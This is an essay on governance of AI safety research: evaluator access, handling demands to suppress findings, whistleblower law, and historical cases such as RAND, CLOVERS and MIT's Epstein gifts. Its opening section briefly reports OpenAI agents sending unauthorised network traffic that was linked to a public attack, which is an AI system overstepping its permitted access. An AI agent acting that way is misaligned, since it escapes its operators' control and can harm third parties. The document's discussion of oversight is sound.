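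The written thresholds probably helped. OpenAI had already committed to safeguards during the development of any Critical model, so staff who wanted to pause work on Astra could cite the company's own rule. But the company was rewriting its safety rules at the same time.

Outside pressure also made continuing harder. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and METR and Redwood were preparing a report on it. By September OpenAI also faced questions from Congress. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier because on 29 September the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price. The pauses show that OpenAI's executives will accept a delay after a public disaster, when they have something else to sell. They are weaker evidence that the executives would accept one after a private warning the week before an important launch.

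In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that companies gather better evidence by recording who made each important decision, who challenged it and what happened next, and publishing a summary. They think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, because a company that listens early may seldom need an emergency stop. The challenger's name would stay confidential so that junior staff could object more safely.

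### Internal audit

Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Someone whose job was to follow up unexplained warnings might have found the problem earlier.

Large companies normally have an internal audit department that checks whether managers follow the company's rules. Its head usually reports to both the chief executive and a committee of the board. The chief executive handles everyday matters such as office space, while the committee receives the findings and approves the budget. The committee must also agree to the head's appointment or dismissal, so a manager who dislikes an audit cannot simply remove the auditor.

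Internal auditors would check whether a promised test took place, whether anyone shortened it and who saw the result. They would not replace safety researchers or decide whether a model is dangerous. In late 2023, an auditor at OpenAI could have compared the Superalignment team's chip use with the 20 per cent of computing power the company had promised it, and told the board about any shortfall. Such checks require access to records more than expertise in AI.

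Other audits would need that expertise, because accountants cannot tell whether a company chose an easy test. The department could borrow researchers from other teams, provided they never audit their own work and their usual managers don't appraise their audit work. Auditors still work for the company and may own its shares. Their reports are confidential, so a board can ignore them if it wants to.

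An AI company listed on the New York Stock Exchange must have an internal audit function, but the rule doesn't require the auditors to look at safety tests. The board's safety committee should put those tests in the annual audit plan and receive the results directly.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. NASA's safety staff never fully solved one problem that this access reduces, which is dependence on other people's summaries. Evaluators with this access depend less on the company's own summaries, but the company chooses the evaluators.

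On 5 October both companies were also still seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would protect secrets but might discourage staff from talking to the evaluators.

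Later that month Anthropic agreed to better terms with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

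Excluding the models' design could matter because some designs may make it harder for people to follow a model's reasoning. The three dismissed OpenAI researchers asked companies to preserve that ability. METR says its report will describe the limits on its access, so readers should at least know what it could not check.

Anthropic offers other evaluators less. It is developing three tiers of access:

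| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can remove details and evaluators can object publicly |
| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. A trial period is understandable, but an evaluator who hopes to gain access and rights has a reason to be agreeable during it.

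Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, since Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation contract by publishing a damaging report.

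Even a well-funded and outspoken evaluator can lose its access if the company grants it voluntarily. Balesni feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and was finalising contracts with them. Those contracts should run for a fixed period of at least two years, and a company that ends one early should have to publish its reasons. The evaluator should also be allowed to list publicly the documents and interviews the company refused to provide.

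METR asked AI companies to allow private interviews with staff because evaluators need employees to speak frankly. An OpenAI researcher who has just seen a colleague dismissed over his contact with METR may decline to be interviewed.

### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no law enforces it. In November the administration had not yet said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The accord may help a safety manager who wants an audit budget and can now cite the chief executive's public promise, but it does little if the chief executive has lost interest.

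California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In 2025, Coggins and colleagues described OpenAI's safety policy as merely a PDF file, but the act makes large developers' policies legally enforceable.

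OpenAI responded by keeping two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it meets its legal duties. In it, the company promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and counts a single incident that could kill more than 50 people as severe. The *Preparedness Framework*, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, also covers practices that go beyond the law. An executive who ignored a recommendation under the *Preparedness Framework* might therefore break no law, as long as the release still complied with the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI also judges for itself which risks are acceptable. The $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue at the $40 billion a year that OpenAI was reportedly earning in August 2026.

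Illinois will require yearly audits that rule out an arrangement like Accenture's. The audits should also give safety staff a reason to record their warnings carefully, because an outsider with legal standing may later ask what happened to those warnings. But a yearly audit will usually come too late to affect a particular launch, so a researcher with a bad result three weeks before a release will still depend on executives or the board to delay it.

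## Handling a demand to change or withhold a finding

Someone who wants to suppress a bad result often finds it easier to call an administrator than to argue with the researcher, because the administrator controls the publication date and may not know the subject well enough to object. The request can sound minor. A minister's adviser might ask for a paragraph to be "softened", or a sponsor might suggest leaving one number for the next report. An administrator who already has a procedure for such calls is less likely to agree to something on the phone and regret it later.

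### The procedure

1. Get the demand in writing. After a telephone call, the administrator can email the caller, describe the request and ask for confirmation and reasons. If the caller won't confirm it, the administrator keeps a note of the call and carries on as planned.
2. Ask for the legal basis, such as a contract clause, a statute or a classification order. The institute's own lawyer should check it. Without a legal basis, the demand is only a comment.
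3. Separate objections about security or privacy from objections to the conclusion. Someone with a security objection should be able to point to particular words and explain what harm they would do. If the person still objects after the security officer has removed those words, the real objection is to the conclusion.
4. Send scientific objections to outside reviewers whom the institute named before the dispute began, with a deadline of about a week. The lead researcher then decides what to change.
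5. Record who asked for what, on what grounds, what the reviewers advised and what changed.
6. Tell the researchers on the day the demand arrives and again when there is a decision. An administrator who negotiates without them, even to protect them, may give away a word that changes the meaning of the result.

The administrator can also ask whether the person making the demand would have objected to a reassuring result, but doesn't have to determine their motive. A sponsor with a selfish motive may still have found a mistake, and the reviewers will treat it like any other.

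In government, a superior may have the legal power to stop publication. An administrator can't simply defy such an order, but can ask for it in writing, with a reason and an end date. If the head of the US institute had done this in June 2026 and kept the reply, Congress could now ask for that document instead of relying on anonymous accounts of who halted the reports.

### Rules to agree before the work starts

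A research contract has to grant the right to publish from the start, because a sponsor has little reason to grant it after seeing a bad result. In the late 1980s a drug company paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions. She found them equivalent. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent, and in January 1995, after the company threatened legal action, she withdrew the paper from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* shortly before it was due to appear. The journal published it in April 1997. The company had criticised her methods, but it was able to keep the result from doctors for those two years because of the contract.

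A better clause gives researchers the right to publish whatever they find and gives the sponsor a fixed period to comment, commonly 30 to 60 days. The sponsor may insist on removing its confidential information, but the contract should list what counts as confidential. Otherwise a company can claim that its model's weaknesses do. Silence should count as consent to publish, and a late comment should not restart the comment period. The contract should also require the sponsor to pay in full, whatever the report concludes.

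If an institute lets researchers attach a signed dissent to a report, it should bar managers from holding the dissent against them when deciding on pay or contract renewal. This protection should also cover researchers who think a report is too alarming.

### An invented case

Suppose an AI company pays an independent institute $900,000 to test whether its new model helps untrained people grow a dangerous bacterium. Untrained volunteers work with a harmless substitute. Ten of the 40 who use the model complete the hardest step, compared with four of the 40 who do not. In its draft report, the institute therefore estimates that the model raises a novice's chance of success from 10 to 25 per cent. The contract gives the company 30 days to comment, and the institute publishes 14 days later.

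| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | The institute sends the company the draft |
| 29 June (day 28) | A vice-president of the company telephones the institute's director and asks her to remove the estimate. She asks for the request in writing and tells the lead researcher |
| 30 June (day 29) | The company emails three objections: the groups were too small, the report would help criminals, and the number would alarm customers. It cites the contract's confidentiality clause |
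| 1 July (day 30) | The comment period ends. The institute's lawyer finds that the clause covers the company's code and customer data but not test results. The director sends the objection about group size to two outside reviewers and the one about criminals to the security officer |
| 8 July | The reviewers and the security officer reply |
| 9 July | The lead researcher settles the text, and the director answers the company in writing |
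| 15 July | The institute publishes |

The company is right that the groups were small. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 31 percentage points, so the model might not help at all. The reviewers advise keeping the estimate and printing that range beside it, and the lead researcher agrees. The security officer removes the bacterium's name and two sentences on technique, but nobody changes anything to reassure customers.

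The published report includes a note: "On 29 June the sponsor asked us to remove the risk estimate. Two outside reviewers advised us to keep it and show how uncertain it is, and we did. We removed three details that could help an attacker. The sponsor's comments and our reply are in the appendix."

The director can do all this without her board. But if the company threatens on 12 July to withhold the last $300,000, she should tell the chair that day, because the board is responsible for the institute's money. She should enclose the reviewers' letters and recommend publishing on time anyway. If the pressure comes from the chair, she should write to every trustee at once.

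If the board orders a short delay and gives written reasons and an end date, she can reasonably stay and record her objection. She should resign if the trustees have heard her and the researchers and still order her to publish the report without the estimate and conceal the removal, or to punish the lead researcher for refusing. She would be carrying out the deception or the punishment herself. Resigning earlier could leave the researchers with a successor more willing to follow such orders.

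Before she leaves, she should have her objection entered in the minutes, make sure the reviewers' letters are in the institute's files, and ask a lawyer what she may say in public. She should not take confidential documents with her. If she agrees to say she is leaving for family reasons, she will help the board hide what it did.

### Federal scientific integrity policies before 2025

The head of a government laboratory usually has no board of this kind. American officials have relied instead on *scientific integrity policies*, written agency rules against political or managerial interference in research and its publication. Agencies developed these policies over about two decades. A typical policy barred officials from suppressing or altering findings, let scientists speak about their work, and named someone to investigate complaints.

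Soon after he took office, President Biden ordered a review that led to the National Science and Technology Council's *Protecting the Integrity of Government Science* (2022). In 2023 the White House gave agencies a model policy, and they had to report publicly on their progress.

The person who investigates complaints is in an awkward position wherever the agency puts them, according to three staff members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Envisioning Federal Scientific Integrity as a Tool to Protect Democracy*. An official in a research office is close to the scientists but may lack the rank to challenge political appointees, while a politically appointed chief scientist has the rank but may not act in good faith. Both may feel unable to investigate the head of the agency.

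That happened in milder form after Hurricane Dorian. In September 2019 President Trump said the storm threatened Alabama. Government forecasters in Birmingham told the public it did not, and five days later their parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, criticised them in an unsigned statement. An outside panel found in 2020 that Neil Jacobs, the agency's acting head, had broken its scientific integrity policy. He kept his job, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him as the agency's permanent head. The policy therefore led to a public finding against a senior official, which has some value, but not to a penalty.

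Berman (2023) argues in a law review note that even the Scientific Integrity Act, a bill that would write scientific integrity policies into law, needs stronger enforcement. Investigators would need better powers to examine accusations against high-level political officials, and rules would be needed so that violators could face consequences. A Scientific American article argues that federal scientists have very few options when politicians manipulate their work.

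Officials from both parties have interfered with scientific findings. The Obama administration pressed scientists to underestimate the size of the 2010 BP oil spill, according to the journalist Ramin Skibba. The Brennan Center lists cases from the Covid-19 pandemic in state and local government, where federal policies gave scientists little help. Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration in New York underreported deaths among nursing home residents by as much as half, and the governor's office in Missouri withheld data showing that mask mandates worked.

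### The "gold standard science" order

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Under the order, agencies' science should be reproducible, open about its methods and uncertainties, and subject to unbiased peer review, among other criteria. The order also replaced the Biden-era integrity policies with those in force on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, until agencies wrote new ones. Each agency head must make a senior appointee responsible for handling alleged violations, through a process that can lead to corrections of scientific information and disciplinary referrals.

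Defenders of the order say that government science had lost public trust partly through its own failings, such as results that nobody could reproduce and forecasts built on unlikely worst cases. They can also point out that the order tells agencies to consider dissenting views and protect the people who hold them. An elected president has a fair claim to set standards for research that the government uses to make rules.

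Critics mostly object to the enforcement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Union of Concerned Scientists staff argue that the order erased much of the progress made under Biden, though they acknowledge that some agencies have kept that progress going. They think the order showed how easily a hostile president could undo the whole system.

Most scientists would accept the criteria, but an official can apply them selectively. Suppose a government laboratory finds that an AI model helps attackers, and the company then withdraws the model. Nobody can repeat the test, so an appointee who dislikes the result could call it irreproducible. Under the order, that appointee might also decide whether the researchers had broken the rules. The order's design creates this risk, but that doesn't show that any appointee has abused the power. An agency could reduce the risk by letting outside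 scientists decide whether a finding meets the criteria.

Congress could make the policies more durable by passing the Scientific Integrity Act. When a House committee considered an earlier version in 2019, one opponent said it would give too much authority to "unelected, unaccountable, unrecallable bureaucrats", according to the American Institute of Physics. Truman had a similar worry in 1947, but it applies more to rules that agencies write for themselves than to rules that Congress writes and can change.

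The Union of Concerned Scientists also wants agencies to post complaints publicly and share enforcement with bodies such as inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office. The accountability office is safer because it works for Congress, whereas inspectors general are exposed to pressure from the president. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

Another proposal is to copy the federal statistical agencies, which have protocols that keep politicians away from data and publication. Such protocols can protect a finding without protecting the person responsible for it. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak employment figures on its usual schedule, and Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

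### The CLOVERS sepsis trial

Career administrators can also restrict scientists, and may believe they are only doing their jobs. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was paying for CLOVERS, a trial of treatments for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can make blood pressure collapse. The trial randomly assigned patients to get either large amounts of fluid first or less fluid and earlier use of drugs that raise blood pressure.

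In August 2018 the advocacy group Public Citizen complained to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees the safety of people in such studies. Charles Natanson and Peter Eichacker, two senior sepsis specialists at NIH's own hospital, had written the analysis behind the complaint. Doctors normally adjust fluids and drugs to each patient's condition, and Public Citizen argued that random assignment would give some patients the wrong treatment. It also objected that no group would receive the usual care, so nobody could tell whether the trial was making patients worse off.

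OHRP met the two doctors that September. When it wanted to question them again, NIH's leaders forbade them to answer, as the Wall Street Journal revealed on 28 April 2019. According to *Outrage of the Month* (Carome, 2019), Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, confirmed giving the order and said that the director, Francis Collins, knew of it. Carome ran the Public Citizen group that had made the complaint. He also quotes a memo from an internal committee of 24 NIH scientists, who were "extremely concerned" that the ban applied even if the doctors spoke as an outside activity.

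Tabak replied that NIH was responsible for choosing who responded on its behalf, and that the matter had "nothing to do with freedom of speech", according to KFF Health News' *Two NIH Doctors 'Forbidden' From Talking To Investigators About Clinical Trial* (2019). That rule is reasonable for an agency's official position. NIH had also let the same two doctors publish criticism of trials it funded earlier, as Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *When the NIH Tries to Muzzle Its Scientists* points out, so it did not object to all such criticism.

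But OHRP was asking the doctors to explain their own analysis, which they could have done without speaking for NIH. NIH also had an interest in the answer. The Einstein article, whose author had worked with Natanson, suggests that NIH may have feared losing money if regulators stopped the trial, or having to admit that its own reviewers had missed a flaw. The government had moved OHRP's predecessor out of NIH about twenty years earlier, largely because of this kind of conflict of interest.

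NIH reversed the ban within days of the newspaper report. The Einstein article partly credits Senator Charles Grassley, but the press release it quotes is dated 6 May, three days after the Journal reported the reversal. He may have contacted NIH earlier, or the publicity alone may have prompted the reversal. On 16 May, Buchanan (2019) agreed in *OHRP Response to Public Citizen* that NIH employees should be free to bring such concerns to her office without fear of reprisal.

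By October 2019 the trial had changed a great deal. Before each patient joined, a doctor had to confirm that either treatment would be good care for that patient. Doctors could also depart from the plan at any time in a patient's interest. The first risk listed on the consent form was now that the assigned treatment might work less well than ordinary care and could increase the risk of death. OHRP concluded in *Crystalloid Liberal or Vasopressors Early Resuscitation in Sepsis Trial* (2020) that the revised trial met federal rules, but it did not rule on the original version. Public Citizen's *Federal Regulators’ Failure to Act Endangered CLOVERS Trial Patients* criticises OHRP for letting the trial enrol patients while these changes were under way.

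Of 1,563 patients, 14.0 per cent of those who received less fluid died before leaving hospital within 90 days, compared with 14.9 per cent of those who received more. The review *Advances in resuscitation and deresuscitation* reports that this difference was not statistically significant and that serious side effects were about equally common in both groups. The results suggest that neither treatment was much worse than the other, but they can't show whether both were worse than usual care, which was the critics' main question.

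An AI institute should let any employee answer questions from its oversight body without asking permission, because an employee who criticizes the institute can provide useful information even if they are wrong about some things. The employee can say that the views are personal, and the institute can send its own reply.

### What the law protects when AI staff disclose a danger

Natanson and Eichacker were well-known government doctors, and a federal regulator was asking to hear from them. Staff at AI companies often have no such regulator. Ordinary American whistleblower law mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, so it may not protect someone who reports a model that is dangerous but legal.

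*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. In June that year, he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

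Sayidali and colleagues also cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and she would struggle to prove retaliation. A good law therefore has to specify who must prove what, as well as which disclosures it protects.

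| Law | Status in late 2026 | Who it covers | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, not yet law | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to deal with a specific danger |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, and breaches of the act |
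| EU whistleblower directive, as extended by the AI Act | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws |

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records that Grassley introduced the federal bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats in May 2025. The Senate sent it to a committee. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

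The bill, S. 1792, would protect staff who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double the lost pay. The bill would fill much of the gap in protection for staff who warn about dangers that are still legal, because it covers a company's failure to respond to those dangers.

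California's law is in force but narrower. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments restricted who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer on a product team who comes across a danger may not qualify, because assessing risk isn't part of the job. Contractors do not qualify. Still, "illusion" is too strong for the protection that remains. Qualifying staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

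Congress could override the state's rules, but Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so it would displace only weaker state AI laws.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people and also protects staff who go public, including to the press, if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach that staff can report. But the directive is unlikely to help a researcher dismissed by an American employer in San Francisco. British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal.

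None of these laws clearly protects an employee who talks to a private evaluator such as METR, the subject of OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed in October. Until one does, the company's contract with the evaluator should forbid the company from punishing staff for sharing information it has approved in writing for sharing. An administrator should also give every researcher a one-page list of the authorities they may lawfully contact, preferably before a dispute arises.

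A company can close outside researchers' accounts or sue them if they probe a model in ways that its terms of use forbid. In a *safe harbour*, the company promises not to do either to people who test in good faith, avoid harming users and report flaws privately before they publish. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed such a promise for AI companies in 2024. The company should not be the sole judge of good faith, because it could then exclude researchers whose findings it disliked.

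## Holding protected researchers and their administrators to account

A contract that guarantees publication protects careless reports as well as careful ones. If an institute takes control of findings away from funders and superiors, it needs other people who can notice bad work and do something about it.

The consequence can be a punishment, a correction or a new procedure, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. They want reviewers to judge how somebody made a decision, not how it turned out. A researcher who used a sound method, stated the uncertainty and was still wrong should publish a correction and keep the job. Otherwise researchers will avoid difficult questions, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

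### Who answers for what

Researchers should answer for their methods, errors, conduct and declared interests. Administrators should answer for money, legal duties, appointments and every intervention in research. The table lists a suggested reviewer for each duty at an independent institute.

| Duty | Who answers for it | Who reviews it | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound methods | The lead researcher | Outside scientists | Require new analysis, or advise the board to stop the researcher from leading studies |
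| Correcting errors | The lead researcher | The chief scientist, or outside scientists if the two disagree | Attach a public warning to the report |
| Conduct | Every researcher | An investigator from outside the team | Recommend discipline or dismissal |
| Declared interests | Researchers and administrators | A conflicts officer who reports to the board | Remove the person from a study or decision |
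| Money | The head and the operations director | An external auditor | Refuse to approve the accounts, which lets funders stop paying |
| Legal duties | The head | Regulators and courts | Impose fines or orders |
| Appointments | Whoever made the appointment | A panel with a majority of outsiders | Reopen the selection |
| Interventions in research | Whoever intervened | The legislature's audit office or, at a charity, trustees who took no part | Publish the intervention and have the board reverse it |

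Some failures involve both researchers and administrators. Suppose a team wrongly reports that a model is safe because it tested the model with 12 volunteers instead of the planned 30. If the lead researcher chose the smaller number to save time, outside scientists should review that choice. If the operations director refused to pay for the other 18, the refusal was an intervention, and the director should have to explain it.

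### RAND and the Vietnam War

Wallsten admires RAND's work on nuclear strategy but says it had enormous influence without democratic oversight. He cites a history by Alex Abella, who argues that RAND's analysts assumed people would behave rationally and predictably, and that this assumption led to catastrophic miscalculations, above all in Vietnam.

Other historians give a more complicated account of the war. Three of them review Mai Elliott's history of RAND's work in Southeast Asia in Martini, Brigham and colleagues (2010), *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia*. Elliott had interviewed prisoners and defectors for RAND in Vietnam.

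In 1964 the Pentagon paid RAND to find out why people joined the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell interviewed captured insurgents and found them disciplined, committed and angry about real injustices. They concluded that the insurgents were effectively the government in much of the countryside, and that American firepower was helping them recruit. They reported this to the American commander in Saigon and then to senior officials in Washington. Harry Rowen, one of the officials, remembered saying that the United States had probably joined the losing side, but the war expanded anyway.

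Some of RAND's managers decided that its research had to be more "actionable". Leon Goure, a specialist on the Soviet Union, took over the project and reported that air power frightened the insurgents without turning villagers against the Americans. RAND's research budget for Vietnam soon rose from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force. Goure regularly briefed the Secretary of Defense, Congress and the press.

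Colleagues who knew the interviews protested that Goure was misreading them. RAND sent a manager, Gus Shubert, to Saigon to investigate, and he found Goure's methods shabby and his conclusions untrustworthy. But Shubert could not control Goure, who stayed in Vietnam until RAND withdrew him in April 1967.

RAND's internal reviewers were much stricter with David Mozingo. In 1966 he wrote a paper that anticipated North Vietnam's ability to launch an offensive in the South. The paper was "reviewed to death", and Mozingo believed his colleagues did not want it to get out. RAND released it after the Tet offensive of 1968 proved him right.

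The historians Robert Brigham and Marilyn Young put most of the blame on the government. They conclude that policymakers knew what was going wrong, or could easily have found out, and that good research made little difference unless it supported decisions policymakers had already made. If so, RAND probably had less power over the war than Abella's account suggests. The evidence is limited because RAND commissioned Elliott's book and had destroyed much of its internal correspondence from the period.

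The lack of oversight still did harm. Most of RAND's work on the war was classified, so a member of Congress who heard one of Goure's briefings had little chance to compare it with the studies that contradicted it. The main people judging his work were a client who liked his conclusions and colleagues who couldn't stop him. RAND also gave its researchers a lot of freedom without always asking what they did with it. Until about 1970, nobody at RAND questioned how Gerald Hickey, an expert on Vietnam's highland peoples, spent his time, and he published fairly little. But that freedom also let him criticise a programme that powerful people in the Pentagon supported.

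### Wallsten's five-year test

Wallsten's five-year test measures only whether an institute's work has informed a decision. Goure's research would have passed it within months, while Zasloff and Donnell's would have failed. The test doesn't measure the quality of the work, so an institute needs a separate test for that.

Wallsten sees part of this problem. He writes that if no policymaker uses one of the institute's models of competition between AI companies, the model may be wrong, the problem may not have needed a model, or the researchers may have explained the model badly. Each failure has a different remedy, so he wants the institute to study how useful its work is and publish honest answers.

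But he would let outside reviewers decide whether the work matters, because any organisation judging its own work will find reasons to say it does. Its staff know their successes better than their omissions, choose which examples to present, and depend on the answer for their jobs.

Reviewers can still reach the wrong conclusion if they see only the evidence the institute selects. They should draw ten reports at random rather than let the institute choose them. They should also ask officials which research they used, and only then show them the institute's claims. An institute that tests models will also need to show reviewers some confidential evidence, since its most useful result may be a flaw that a company quietly fixed.

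Five years is a reasonable period for research on strategy, but it's too long for a body that publishes test results every month, which should probably have its first review after two years. Any test based on visible results also makes institutions drift towards whatever they can measure, as Wallsten describes elsewhere in his paper. Reviewers should therefore ask which important questions the institute has avoided, as well as what it has achieved.

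### Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to MIT

Administrators can escape review as easily as researchers. In 2008 the financier Jeffrey Epstein pleaded guilty to two sex offences, one of them involving a minor. Between 2002 and 2017 he made ten donations to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worth $850,000 in total, nine of them after his conviction (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020, *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*). MIT hired Braceras, Chunias and Martin, all lawyers, to investigate after the press revealed the gifts.

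In 2013 three MIT vice-presidents (the general counsel, the treasurer and the head of fundraising) learned that Jeffrey Epstein was giving money to the Media Lab, an MIT research centre. They knew about his crimes. MIT had no policy on controversial donors, so they made up informal rules that allowed his gifts as long as they stayed small and he did not publicise them. They hoped this would stop him from using MIT to repair his reputation. Epstein repeatedly ignored the rule about publicity, according to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*. Several employees warned their superiors against taking the money, without success.

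The gifts also influenced whom the Media Lab employed. Epstein introduced a German researcher to the lab's director, Joi Ito, and gave $300,000 to support the researcher's work. Braceras and colleagues found that the lab hired him largely because Epstein subsidised the cost. A donor who proposes a researcher and pays for him comes close to making the appointment, even if the donor never asks about the results.

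The lawyers concluded that the vice-presidents had made serious errors of judgement in good faith, but had not violated any policy because none existed. Misconduct can be hard to punish when a university has no written rules. Times Higher Education's *MIT blames Epstein scandal on lack of clear donor policy* (2020) describes an outcome that excused the top leadership and brought limited sanctions. That is slightly unfair to the lawyers, who named the officials and criticised their decision. But by the time the report appeared in January 2020, two of the three vice-presidents had left the university's leadership and the third had given notice. Ito had resigned in September 2019, after further press coverage. MIT placed Professor Seth Lloyd on paid leave because the lawyers found that he had deliberately failed to tell the university about Epstein's record when he accepted two gifts in 2012.

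According to MIT News, the lawyers who ran the inquiry reported to MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, as well as to the trustees' executive committee, even though they had to establish what Reif himself had known. Reif withdrew from the committee's work on the inquiry, and the lawyers, who collected more than 610,000 emails and documents, said that MIT had put no constraints on them. They found that Reif had not known about Epstein's crimes when the university took the money. Nothing suggests that they were wrong, but the finding would be more convincing if they had reported only to people whose conduct was not in question.

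When the report came out, MIT still had no formal written policy on such donors. It had set up two committees to write rules and put three senior officials in charge of a temporary check on significant gifts. A safety institute should adopt rules before it accepts its first donation. The rules should name the person who may accept gifts, require the trustees to approve any exception in writing, and forbid anonymous donors from paying for particular researchers.

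### What each check can miss

A financial audit would probably not have stopped Epstein's gifts. Auditors check whether an institution's income and spending match its records, and the gifts to the Media Lab were in MIT's donor records. MIT's auditors would also have had no reason to find a $60,000 personal gift from Epstein, which Lloyd put in his own bank account in 2005 or 2006. Audits are good for finding theft and careless spending, but they can't show whether it was wise to accept a donation or whether the research was worth paying for.

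Disclosing funders would have worked better in this case, since the vice-presidents relied on secrecy. An institute should publish each donor's name, the amount, the purpose and any post the money pays for. Readers can then allow for possible bias, though they can't measure it. A charity can satisfy this rule by naming a foundation that is passing on somebody else's money, so the institute should also ask where large grants originally came from.

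Peer reviewers can find a weak argument or a faulty calculation in a report. They usually can't see tests that the researchers ran but left out, and they may be hardest on conclusions they dislike. Researchers can reduce the problem of omitted tests by registering their test plan before they start, and the institute can reduce reviewer bias by publishing the reviews.

*Replication*, in which a second team repeats the test, can uncover mistakes that no reader would notice, but it is expensive. Suppose an institute publishes 30 reports a year, a fifth of them have serious errors, and a repeat always finds the error. Repeating the tests from three randomly chosen reports would give the institute about a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one bad report, and repeating six would give it about a 77 per cent chance. Replication is harder in AI because companies change or withdraw their models,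 so contracts should require the company to keep the tested version available for, say, a year.

A periodic external review can examine the whole institute, including questions its staff never asked. Its value depends heavily on who picks the reviewers. In a small field, a director can easily assemble a panel of friends, so an outside scientific academy should choose most of the members.

A published record of interference shows who asked for changes to a report and what happened next. But administrators often keep the record and may also be the people interfering. Staff therefore need to be able to add entries without a manager's permission, and an auditor should compare the record with a sample of emails.

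The founding document can also set a date by which the institute must show why it should continue. An institute that has become useless then closes by default, instead of surviving until somebody makes a case for closing it. But a minister who dislikes the institute's findings may only have to wait for that date to close it. The document should therefore limit the grounds for the decision to the institute's quality, conduct and usefulness, require written reasons, and let the staff finish and publish any work already under way.

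### Publishing outside peer review

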